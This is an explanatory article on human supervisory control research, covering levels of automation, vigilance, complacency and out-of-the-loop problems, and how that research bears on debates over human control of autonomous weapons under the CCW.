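# Human supervisory control research and its use in rules on autonomous weapons

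## What is human supervisory control?

In human supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automated system, monitors it and intervenes from time to time, while a computer handles the moment-to-moment control. Airline pilots work this way for most of a flight, as do the crews of power stations and chemical plants. The term also refers to a branch of human factors research (the study of how people and equipment fit together) that examines how such supervisors perform and why they fail. Since 2014, campaigners, lawyers and diplomats have drawn on that research in a dispute about weapons that can select their own targets. Many of the parties agree that people must keep control of these weapons but disagree about what those people would have to know and do.

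Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave the field its standard definition. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes a strict sense and a broader one. In the strict sense, one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer itself closes a control loop, a repeated cycle of measuring, comparing and acting. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature, compares it with the setting and switches the heating on or off; the householder only chooses the setting. The broader sense also covers a computer that condenses raw data into a display, or expands a short command into detailed actions, without reacting to the results. This includes military software that recommends targets and leaves the attack to people.

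The term "supervisory control" comes from an analogy with managing human staff. A manager gives general directions, and subordinates turn them into detailed work and report the results in summary. Sheridan and Hennessy noticed that the analogy is awkward because the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer" and so may not know whether the computer is responding to events or merely running through a sequence. The supervisor also cannot follow everything that happens in a complex system at once.

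### The supervisor's five tasks

Sheridan and Hennessy divided the work into five tasks: plan, instruct the computer, monitor, intervene and learn. The crew of an airliner on autopilot does all five. They plan by choosing a route, a cruising altitude and a fuel reserve, which requires understanding what the autopilot can and cannot do. They instruct it by entering the route and altitude into the flight computer, where a mistyped waypoint will send the aircraft to the wrong place. Then they monitor, comparing height, speed and heading with the plan and changing a setting when air traffic control asks for a turn. How closely they check depends on how much they trust the automation, which may be more or less reliable than they think. If something goes wrong, they intervene by giving the autopilot a new task or by disconnecting it and flying by hand. Afterwards they learn from what happened.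 A pilot who has seen one descent mode respond late in a tailwind, for example, will plan the next descent differently.

These tasks feed back into one another at different speeds. Small adjustments during monitoring take effect almost at once. Intervening and then re-instructing the computer takes longer, and what a crew learns may not change a plan until the next flight. This division is useful for thinking about weapons because an armed force can split the tasks among several people. An officer who is only allowed to stop an attack monitors and intervenes, but someone else did the planning and instructing, perhaps weeks earlier.

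Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, lists six tasks rather than five. The additional task, between monitoring and intervening, is to discover that the automation has failed or has finished. The addition is sensible, since a person can watch a screen attentively and still not see that anything is wrong. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 experienced developers supervising AI coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks with little help) and identified seven stages, including waiting, reviewing the finished work and fixing it by hand. They reworked Sheridan's scheme because his machines largely executed human instructions, while a coding agent has more freedom in how it does the job.

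### From radar screens to control rooms

The field grew out of the Second World War. *Forty-five years of man-machine systems* (Sheridan, 2020), a history that dates from the mid-1980s, describes cockpits, gun sights and radios that did not fit their operators, with displays they could not read and controls they could not reach. Radar posed a different problem because operators had to wait for faint echoes that seldom came. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied for the Royal Air Force why operators on anti-submarine patrols missed echoes as a watch wore on. Wartime work on radar and sonar also produced signal detection theory, a mathematical treatment of how to tell a signal from noise. Psychologists later applied it to human observers, using it to measure a person's ability to tell the two apart separately from their readiness to report a signal.

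Supervisory control in Sheridan's sense came from remote manipulation. Around 1945 Raymond Goertz, at Argonne National Laboratory, developed mechanical arms that let a worker outside a sealed "hot cell" handle the radioactive material inside. Over longer distances, signal delay made direct control slow. A radio signal takes more than a second each way between Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth who steers a lunar arm directly has to make a small movement, wait to see the result and move again. In 1967 William Ferrell and Sheridan proposed sending the remote machine a whole segment of the task and letting a computer on the spot complete it with its own sensors. Sheridan recalled in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* that the method had advantages even without a delay, wherever avoiding a collision or a dropped object required quicker reactions than a distant operator could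 provide. Designers of missile defences hand the inner control loop to a computer for much the same reason.

Computers reached the cockpit next, and airline pilots became managers of several automatic systems. The nuclear industry paid little attention to the supervisor until the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after which it "suddenly 'discovered' human factors", in Sheridan's words. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. When a panel light went out, the operators thought the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. They cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. They had the authority and the switches to prevent this, but they did not know the actual state of the plant.

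Military command was a late addition to research on human supervisory control. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan identified ten problems for people who supervise automation in forces that share information over a network.

### In, on and out of the loop

Debates about weapons use terms from the control loop. In *Losing Humanity*, Human Rights Watch (2012) sorted robotic weapons into three classes. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons do both without any human input or interaction.

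"Approval control" and "veto control" are plainer terms for having a person "in the loop" and "on the loop", respectively. Under approval control, the machine selects a target and a person must approve the attack. Under veto control, the machine attacks unless a person stops it within a limited time. If the operator is distracted and does nothing, the attack is held up under approval control but goes ahead under veto control.

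The labels show less about human control than they seem to. Human Rights Watch itself treated an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" if the supervision was so limited that the operator was effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons had a separate term, "human-supervised autonomous weapon system", but still counted such systems as autonomous weapons, as *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic (IHRC), pointed out. *Humanwashing* (2026) goes further, arguing that placing a human in, on or next to the loop reveals little about who controls what. It distinguishes a control loop, through which instructions flow back to the machine, from an information loop, which keeps the person aware of events. Someone can be in either loop without being in the other. For example,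 an officer who has a working stop button but doesn't know what the weapon is about to hit is in the control loop but not the information loop.

Psychologists use "the out-of-the-loop problem" to mean a problem of information, the difficulty a person has in taking over from automation after only watching it. A pilot can have this problem even with both hands on the controls. Researchers also use scales called levels of automation, which are meant to describe the division of work between person and machine more exactly than the terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop".

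### Autonomous weapons and the law of attack

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The US Defense Department and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) share the core of this definition, according to *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay from the European Society of International Law (ESIL). A loitering munition that circles over an area and dives on any radar it detects would qualify, because a person launches it but doesn't choose which radar it attacks.

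A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets or actions for a person to decide on. Sheridan made a similar distinction in 1984 between a decision aid, which answers questions and gives advice like a research staff, and a supervisory computer, which carries out commands like a production staff. One console can include both. A decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon, because a person still decides on the attack. But someone who accepts one recommendation after another, with a few seconds for each, does almost the same job as an operator under approval control.

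Attackers must obey international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, whatever technology they use. IHL limits whom and what they may attack and how. Its rule of distinction permits attacks only on fighters and military objectives, so someone has to judge from the context what a person or building is, such as whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer guarding livestock or a soldier trying to surrender. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Applying it means weighing lives against military gain, which have no common unit. The duty to take precautions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose means that spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be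 unlawful. They must judge how much checking they have time for and notice when the facts have changed.

The duty to cancel is very close to Sheridan's monitoring and intervening. The ICRC (2022) uses similar language in its proposed limits on autonomous weapons, which include requirements for "effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". Proportionality fits Sheridan's framework less well. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) observes that the framework was built for physical systems "with clear ground truth". An experimenter can score a pilot against an aircraft's correct altitude, but there is no correct value for whether civilian harm is excessive, and even a person's status as a civilian may remain in doubt after the attack.

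### The CCW and "meaningful human control"

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that 128 countries have ratified the treaty and that they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Informal expert meetings began in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) later took over and drafted elements for an instrument. In November 2026 the member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules.

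Much of this discussion has centred on "meaningful human control", a phrase that came from campaigners. Article 36, a British organisation that works to limit harm from weapons, began calling for such control over individual attacks in 2013. Its managing partner, Richard Moyes, and the political scientist Heather Roff explained the idea to CCW delegates in 2016. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016) starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a fire button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

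They then listed what human control needs: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user about the intended outcome, the technology and the context; timely human action and the possibility of timely intervention; and accountability. They deliberately left the threshold open, writing that the word "meaningful" mainly signals that the concept needs further definition and that where to set the threshold would be a political decision.

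Their premise about the fire button, though, rests partly on facts that researchers can test, such as how often an operator notices a wrong recommendation or how long it takes to understand a situation well enough to stop an action. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics*, the ICRC concluded from a 2018 meeting of experts that civilian experience with autonomous systems can inform limits on weapons. The roboticist Noel Sharkey went further in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, where he adapted levels of control from the research and set out which of them can make human control of a weapon lawful. Sheridan and Hennessy had been more cautious about their own field in 1984, when they warned that its principles would have to be shown to be relevant in real systems. Most of the evidence still comes from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories, and it remains to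 be seen whether lawmakers can use it to determine which human roles in an attack are real control.

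## How is control divided between person and machine?

Researchers have described the division of work between people and machines in three main ways: a list of what each does better, a scale from manual to automatic, and a model that splits a task into stages and rates each stage separately on that scale. Later proposals on autonomous weapons borrow mostly from the scale, whose weaknesses are easier to see when it is compared with the other two.

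### Fitts's list

In the summer of 1950, ten American psychologists, led by Paul Fitts of Ohio State University, studied how air traffic controllers and pilots worked and what future equipment should do for them. Their 1951 report for the National Research Council compares people with "present-day machines" in 11 respects. Engineers call this comparison the Fitts list.

The psychologists judged people better at six things: detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information for years and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from cases to a general rule), and exercising judgement. They judged machines better at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Some entries were based on measurements.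 In one flight experiment, pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to begin righting the aircraft once they could see their instruments. The psychologists admitted that other entries were "little better than informed opinions".

Read literally, the list is a rule for giving each function to whichever side does it better. People who argue about weapons often reason this way, leaving judgements about civilians to a person and fast aiming to a computer. But Fitts's group warned that they could not foresee what machines would one day do, and much of the human column is now out of date. As de Winter and Dodou observed in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (2011), machine learning has brought inductive reasoning to computers, which also beat people at chess and, in some conditions, at recognising faces. An argument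 for human control that rests only on people being better at a task fails once machines can do it as well. Roff and Moyes took as a premise that it is unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control, a view that does not depend on who performs better.

Fitts later called his list "trivial and somewhat misleading", but engineers kept using it. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tests it on a task that a person and a robot do together.

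In the 1951 report, the psychologists doubted that a person could watch an automatic system for hours and then take over when it failed, because the person would grow bored and would not understand the traffic well enough to act. They recommended that machines monitor people instead. Railways already worked this way, with staff moving the trains and automatic equipment guarding against collisions. In a weapon built on the same principle, a person would choose the target and an automatic lock would block fire into a protected area.

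### Ten levels of automation

Fitts's group also sketched four possible control systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one with a human monitor, a semi-automatic one in which people perform the critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) divided automation into finer levels in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles with mechanical arms and sensors, which had to work where divers could not safely go. Sheridan wrote in a later textbook, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, that the levels were meant to counter the common belief that a system was either automated or not.

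| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing, until the person hands over a finished decision to carry out | The whole job up to that point |
| 2 | Helps by working out the options | Choosing what to do |
| 3 | Helps work out the options and suggests one | Choosing, with freedom to ignore the suggestion |
| 4 | Selects an action | Deciding whether to do it |
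| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Approving or refusing |
| 6 | Selects an action and announces it in ample time for the person to stop it | Stopping it, if necessary |
| 7 | Does the whole job and always reports what it did | Reading the report |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Does the whole job and reports only if its program finds that the person should know | Reading a report that may not come |
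| 10 | Determines whether to do the job at all, does it, and reports only if its program finds that the person should know | Nothing, unless a report comes |

The computer begins to suggest actions at level 3 of the scale. At level 5 it acts on approval, and at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes the action. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. Approval and veto are therefore one level apart, and Noel Sharkey kept them as separate levels when he reduced the scale to five levels for weapons.

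Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in what the person is told afterwards, not in who acts, so the scale measures control at its lower levels and information at its upper levels. A report after a weapon's attack may help an investigator or prevent the next mistake, but it comes too late to protect the people the weapon has hit.

Readers who see "the ten levels" in a paper on weapons also have to check which version the writer used. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scale so that the computer offers a full set of options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and suggests a single one only at level 4. It also changed level 6, which gave the person ample time to stop the action in the 1978 version but allows only a restricted time for a veto in the 2000 version. "Level 6" could therefore describe an officer who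 has ten minutes, enough to telephone an observer near the target and ask what is there, or one who has ten seconds and can only believe or disbelieve the screen.

### Four stages, each with its own level

The more important change in 2000 was to set levels of automation for separate functions instead of one level for a whole system. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a task into four types of function: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. To choose the degree, the designer first considers how it would affect the people involved, including their workload and awareness of the situation, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be.

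An air-defence battery might automate tracking and classification but leave firing to a person. Its radar receives thousands of echoes. Software discards those that resemble birds or rain and combines the rest into tracks, each with a height, a speed and a heading. This stage, called information acquisition, is almost entirely automatic. The operator sees symbols for the tracks but never the discarded echoes.

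In the next stage, analysis, the software compares every track with stored profiles of aircraft and missiles, checks whether a friendly transponder has replied, and attaches a label such as "hostile missile". It also calculates where and when the object will land. The operator again does almost nothing, though a well-designed console would let her open a track and see why it received its label.

The operator then chooses whether to engage. In this battery the software recommends nothing, so the choice is manual and would rank at or near the bottom of the ten-level scale. If she decides to fire, she presses a button and the interceptor steers itself to the target, so even in "manual firing" only the start of the final stage is manual.

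Suppose a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder descends steeply towards its base, and the software labels it a hostile missile. The operator has 40 seconds. She can hold fire, but all she knows about the object is the label, the predicted point of impact and the countdown, which all came from the two automated stages. To hold fire, she must gamble that the label is wrong while the screen shows a missile about to hit a town. The attacker has a legal duty to verify the target, but in this battery the software did most of the verifying before the operator had anything to decide.

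A second battery's crew might read the radar echoes directly, check flight plans and call unidentified aircraft by radio before pressing the same button. Ranking both batteries by how they fire would give them the same low number, although the second crew has its own evidence and the first has almost none. Averaging over the four stages would give the first battery a middling number that fits none of its stages. A single number also leaves out targets that never reach the operator, such as a real missile whose echo the software discards as rain.

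The model does not clearly separate analysis from decision-making. It classes software that sorts tracks by threat as analysis, but if the software puts one track at the top of the list in red when the operator has only seconds to decide, it has effectively recommended an attack. A manufacturer could still truthfully describe the console as having highly automated analysis and no automated decision-making.

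*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment with pilots that comes close to this example. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target while the pilot controlled weapon release. The experimenters compared this with manual control and full automation. Pilots made more tracking errors under manual control than in either automated condition, and they responded faster to a monitoring task under partial than under full automation. The experimenters took the results as support for leaving weapon release to pilots. The faster responses are evidence that dividing the work can keep a pilot more alert than full automation does. But tracking error and response time measure only flying and monitoring, and a pilot could do well on both while releasing a weapon at a target that the computer had misidentified.

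### The dispute over levels

Some researchers reject function allocation altogether. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, Dekker and Woods (2002) criticised the Fitts list, nicknamed MABA-MABA for "men are better at, machines are better at", and its descendants. They argued that allocating functions assumes a machine can replace a person in one part of a job without changing the rest. In practice, automation changes the job, and people adapt their skills and routines to it. For example, once software labels the tracks in an air-defence battery, the crew reads fewer echoes and spends its time deciding when to believe the labels. Comparing the old strengths and weaknesses of people and machines could not have assigned this task, because it did not exist before. Dekker and Woods did not think a more refined allocation method would help, and wanted designers to ask how people and machines can "get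 along together".

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) traces the fault to the field's beginnings, when human factors engineers tried to make people perform as reliably as machines. This is slightly unfair to Fitts's group, who assigned improvisation and judgement to people because the group could not describe these abilities in mechanical terms.

De Winter and Dodou replied that calls for partnership do not help an engineer decide whether to automate a particular function, and that they are hard to test because they predict so little. They cited another researcher, Lintern, who thought that anyone who gave up on function allocation could not expect engineers to listen. They also defended the Fitts list as a theory of how designers do divide work, and thought it described the main pattern correctly, since designers mostly automate what machines do better. This may well be true, but it doesn't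 help someone who wants to know how designers should divide the work in a weapon.

The two positions are closer than they seem. Like Dekker and Woods, Parasuraman and colleagues started from the premise that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". The two groups disagree about whether knowing the type and level of automation helps predict the change.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, made a more practical criticism in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). Its task force had reviewed many Pentagon-funded studies of "levels of autonomy" and called them "counter-productive" because they drew attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. The task force pointed out that a mission has many functions, some of them simultaneous, and that the person and computer may share each one differently as the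 mission goes on. One system can therefore be at several levels at once. The imaginary battery already operates at several levels, and its crew might also switch it to automatic fire during a mass raid and back to manual afterwards.

The task force thought that much of the trouble came from misreading Sheridan. He had offered terms for describing what a person and a machine were doing at a given moment. The armed services had turned popular accounts of them into development plans, treating each level as a harder stage for engineers to reach. The resulting designs were brittle and needed extra staff to cover the gaps. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* supports this reading. It responds to the complaint that the levels gave designers no guidance by saying that the original paper was not meant to provide any.

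The task force recommended that, instead of using levels, designers specify which functions belong to the computer and which to a person, at each rank in the chain of command and in each phase of a mission. It also recommended that they state the trade-offs, such as when software that is more precise in familiar situations becomes more brittle in unfamiliar ones. The four-stage model had already separated the functions, but the chain of command is a valuable addition. Days before the battery's operator sat down, a headquarters may have set the boundaries of the defended zone and the criteria for "hostile", and a scale applied only to her console would omit those decisions.

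The task force wanted the Pentagon to use more autonomous systems, and it complained that talk of levels of autonomy fed commanders' fears of uncontrolled machines. It assured them that no machine is fully autonomous, any more than a soldier is. That is right in the sense that somebody always builds the system, sets its limits and sends it out. But by that standard, even a loitering munition that nobody can recall after launch counts as supervised, so the word "supervised" no longer distinguishes between the weapons under debate. The task force's criticism of levels is much more convincing than this reassurance.

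Levels remain useful for comparing designs if the comparison is narrow enough. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, tested people on a simulated control task and varied who generated the options and who selected among them. When person and computer generated options jointly, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone. When the computer made the selection, people had a lower workload and better situation awareness, but performance improved only slightly. Nobody could have predicted the result for jointly generated options from the total amount of automation, because the shared arrangement lies between the manual and the automatic one and did worse than both. The experimenters found the pattern because they varied the automation of one function at a time. A weapons rule that demanded "level 5" would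 also have to specify the function and the phase of the attack.

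## Why do people miss the failures of automation they monitor?

Veto control works only if someone notices in time that the machine is about to do the wrong thing. An operator who has to take over from a failing autopilot or reactor control system must also notice the failure in time. People miss such failures because their attention fades during a long watch and because they check a machine less once it has worked well for a while. After a period of only watching, they may also look at the right display and not understand it quickly enough to act. A rule that addresses one of these problems, such as a limit on shift length, may do nothing about the others.

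### The vigilance decrement

In 1948 Norman Mackworth published an experiment prompted by a wartime question about radar operators. British servicemen watched a blank clock face for two hours while a pointer moved one small step each second. Twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the men had to report it. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement.

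Mackworth found that shorter watches, breaks, feedback and, in the short term, amphetamines improved performance. Feedback is the hardest of these to provide outside a laboratory, because nobody can tell an operator which signals she missed unless someone else saw them.

In a later American experiment, 26 men and 26 women spent two hours watching 16 targets on a simulated air traffic display and reporting changes in the letters and numbers. They responded more slowly as the session went on. Under veto control, delays matter as much as misses, because an operator who has 10 seconds to stop an attack and notices the problem after 12 is too late.

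### Complacency

Unlike Mackworth's observers, most supervisors have several jobs at once. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested 40 people in two experiments on a simple flight simulator. In the first, participants steered and managed fuel by hand for four half-hour sessions while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability was constant for some participants, either high (it caught 87.5% of faults) or low (56%), and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

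After about 20 minutes, the people with constant automation caught about a third of the faults that the system missed, while those whose automation kept changing caught about four-fifths. In the second experiment, monitoring was the only task, and people detected faults very efficiently whether the automation was constant or not. The faults were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work and the automation gave them no reason to keep looking. An officer who supervises a weapon while answering the radio and keeping track of friendly units is in much the same position.

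Parasuraman and colleagues called their result the first empirical evidence of how "complacency" affects performance. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued in *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004) that the word merely relabels the error, because the missed fault is both what complacency is supposed to explain and the proof that the operator was complacent. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that even a perfectly sensible monitor will miss things. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and an operator with other duties checks the gauge once a minute. She will miss five faults out of six, although once a minute may be often enough for a gauge that rarely fails. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to establish how often she should have looked and then show that she looked less often.

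The 1993 experiment recorded missed faults but not where people were looking, so it doesn't fully meet Moray's test. But the people who did poorly included some whose automation missed nearly half of all faults. A system that unreliable needs a lot of checking, and it is hard to justify neglecting it as a sensible use of time. This doesn't make complacency a character flaw, since similar people did well when the automation was erratic or when they had nothing else to do.

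Later experiments came closer to real working conditions by including only one failure. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring several displays. Realistic levels of automation reliability severely impaired their monitoring, which also got worse as they gained experience with the system. People tend to miss the first failure and do better on later ones, so experiments with many failures in a session probably overestimate how well people monitor automation.

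### Out of the loop

A person can also watch closely and still be slow to take over. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave students a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and varied how much control the students kept. Then the expert system failed and the students had to decide for themselves. Those who had left more to the system took longer to decide and had lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening and what would come next. A later analysis scored both effects at −0.84, on a scale where 0 means no relation and −1 means that every increase in automation makes things worse.

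Navigation was the students' only task, so competing work cannot explain this result, although it can explain the result of the complacency experiment. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. Memory researchers have found a similar effect, in which people remember words they produced better than words they only read. An air-defence operator who sorts radar tracks herself will remember which one she was unsure about, but if software sorts them, she sees the same labels without knowing which were doubtful.

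Endsley's later experiment with David Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, complicates this account. As in the earlier finding, its 30 participants recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had better awareness when the computer made the selection, which does not fit that finding. Evidently, awareness and the ability to take over don't always improve or decline together.

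Research on driving suggests that drivers' awareness under automation depends largely on what they do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review, found that drivers with either kind of automation had poorer situation awareness than manual drivers if they turned to other tasks. Drivers who were told or motivated to look for objects around them could have better awareness than manual drivers. The evidence on partially automated cars, which the driver must still supervise, is also mixed. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine studies that had disagreed about whether such cars change the driver's workload. Some of those studies had found a marked increase in glances away from the road. These cars use machine learning to recognise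 lanes and other vehicles, so they are closer to current weapons technology than a 1990s expert system is. However, their drivers are members of the public with little training in supervision.

People can supervise some machine-learning systems without watching them continuously. The developers whom Park and colleagues observed in 2026 could review an AI coding agent's work after it had finished and fix it, but nobody can undo an attack.

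### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why these weaknesses do the most damage in highly automated systems. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable and tries to eliminate them from the system. The designer's own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. The designer also leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. These form an arbitrary collection, mainly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

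Taking over from automation requires manual skill. When experienced operators change a setting in a chemical plant, they make few adjustments and the output moves smoothly to its new value. Novices overshoot, correct too far and send the output swinging back and forth. This skill decays without use, so experts who have spent years monitoring may perform like novices. When the output swings, they can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or they have misjudged their own correction. They also usually take over because something unusual has happened, which calls for more skill than normal operation.

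An operator's knowledge of the plant decays as well, because people most easily recall what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the results, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that later generations would not have those skills.

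Even a skilled and knowledgeable operator needs to know the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the plant was behaving. An operator who has to act on a sudden alarm has had no such preparation and must decide with very little information.

Monitoring automation is no easier than taking over from it. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour if very little happens. This is too absolute, since Mackworth's observers still caught more than 70% of the jumps in their last half-hour, but catching only 70% of attacks on the wrong target would be a poor record. Designers therefore add alarms, and then someone has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because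 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, which keeps the readings steady until the problem is beyond control.

Bainbridge's argument about checking decisions bears most directly on weapons. A computer can make a fully specified decision faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person can't verify in real time that it is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the designers used a computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why that judgement should decide whether to accept the result. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". It is easier when the person has separate evidence, as when an air-defence crew checks flight plans and calls aircraft by radio.

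Bainbridge thought that failures that unfold within a few seconds require a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, in her view they should not build the plant. By that standard, giving an operator a few seconds to veto an attack is no safeguard against a weapon attacking the wrong people.

Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise taking over. *The ironies of human factors* extends the argument to procedures, training and design, few of which would work if people did not adapt.

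Bainbridge relied more on reasoning than on measurement. Some of her evidence was anecdotal, such as an account of a plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching it to manual. She also cited a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Her paper gave later researchers a clear prediction that the more a machine had been doing for people, the worse they would cope with a failure.

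### The lumberjack effect

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues tested that prediction in a meta-analysis, which statistically combined the results of 18 earlier experiments. Each experiment had compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it did more within one stage of the task or took over later stages, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. The predicted pattern is called the "lumberjack effect", after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

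Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated, then ranked them again by performance, giving two conditions the same rank if they did not differ significantly. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (exactly opposite orders) to +1 (the same order). If an experiment had three degrees of automation and people did significantly better only with the highest, its tau would be 0.82. The researchers then averaged the taus across experiments.

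| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine operation is the best supported of these results. The harm to performance after a breakdown is statistically significant but less consistent, appearing in five of the nine experiments. The result for awareness was only just significant, and awareness improved in two experiments. Tau also measures only how consistently performance changed, not how much, so a half-second delay and a ten-second delay would score the same if both were statistically significant.

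The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared a machine that only gathered or analysed information with one that also helped to choose the action. The average tau rose to +0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 after a breakdown. The researchers concluded that if it matters that people can take over, they should keep some role in choosing and carrying out actions. For a weapon, this would favour software that displays information about a target over software that recommends an attack.

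The −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments appear to have measured performance after a breakdown. Both tested students, and both were conducted by Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. It is plausible that performance after a breakdown suffers more when automation goes from informing people to deciding for them, since a person who no longer chooses has less reason to think the situation through. But two experiments from one group cannot show that this change matters as much everywhere.

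### Do trained crews show the same effect?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study operators in realistic simulators, doubt that the effect extends to complex work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students. Those four showed little sign of the general pattern. This is a fair criticism of the meta-analysis, but it is not much evidence that professionals are immune. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured what happened after a breakdown, and it found no effect either way.

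In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) reported a far more realistic experiment of their own. Licensed nuclear crews carried out procedures in a full-scale control room simulator with varying degrees of automation. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, although it had been predicted to fall. The researchers found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled failures.

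Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the fault was in a valve of the plant's pressure relief system, not in the automation. The automation was software that guided the crews through test procedures, and it kept working. Working software might well help people deal with a broken valve, but that doesn't show how they would cope if the software itself broke down or gave them a wrong step.

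They also disputed how the experiment measured awareness. In the usual method, which Endsley developed, researchers pause the simulation, blank the screens and ask people about the current state of the system. The nuclear crews instead judged which readings were important. As Wickens and colleagues observed, an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open or closed. The operators at Three Mile Island made that kind of mistake. The crews also reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in performance.

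Three of the four people who wrote this reply had also worked on the meta-analysis, so they were defending their own result. Their objection about the type of failure is still convincing, though they called the effect's relevance to real workplaces an open issue.

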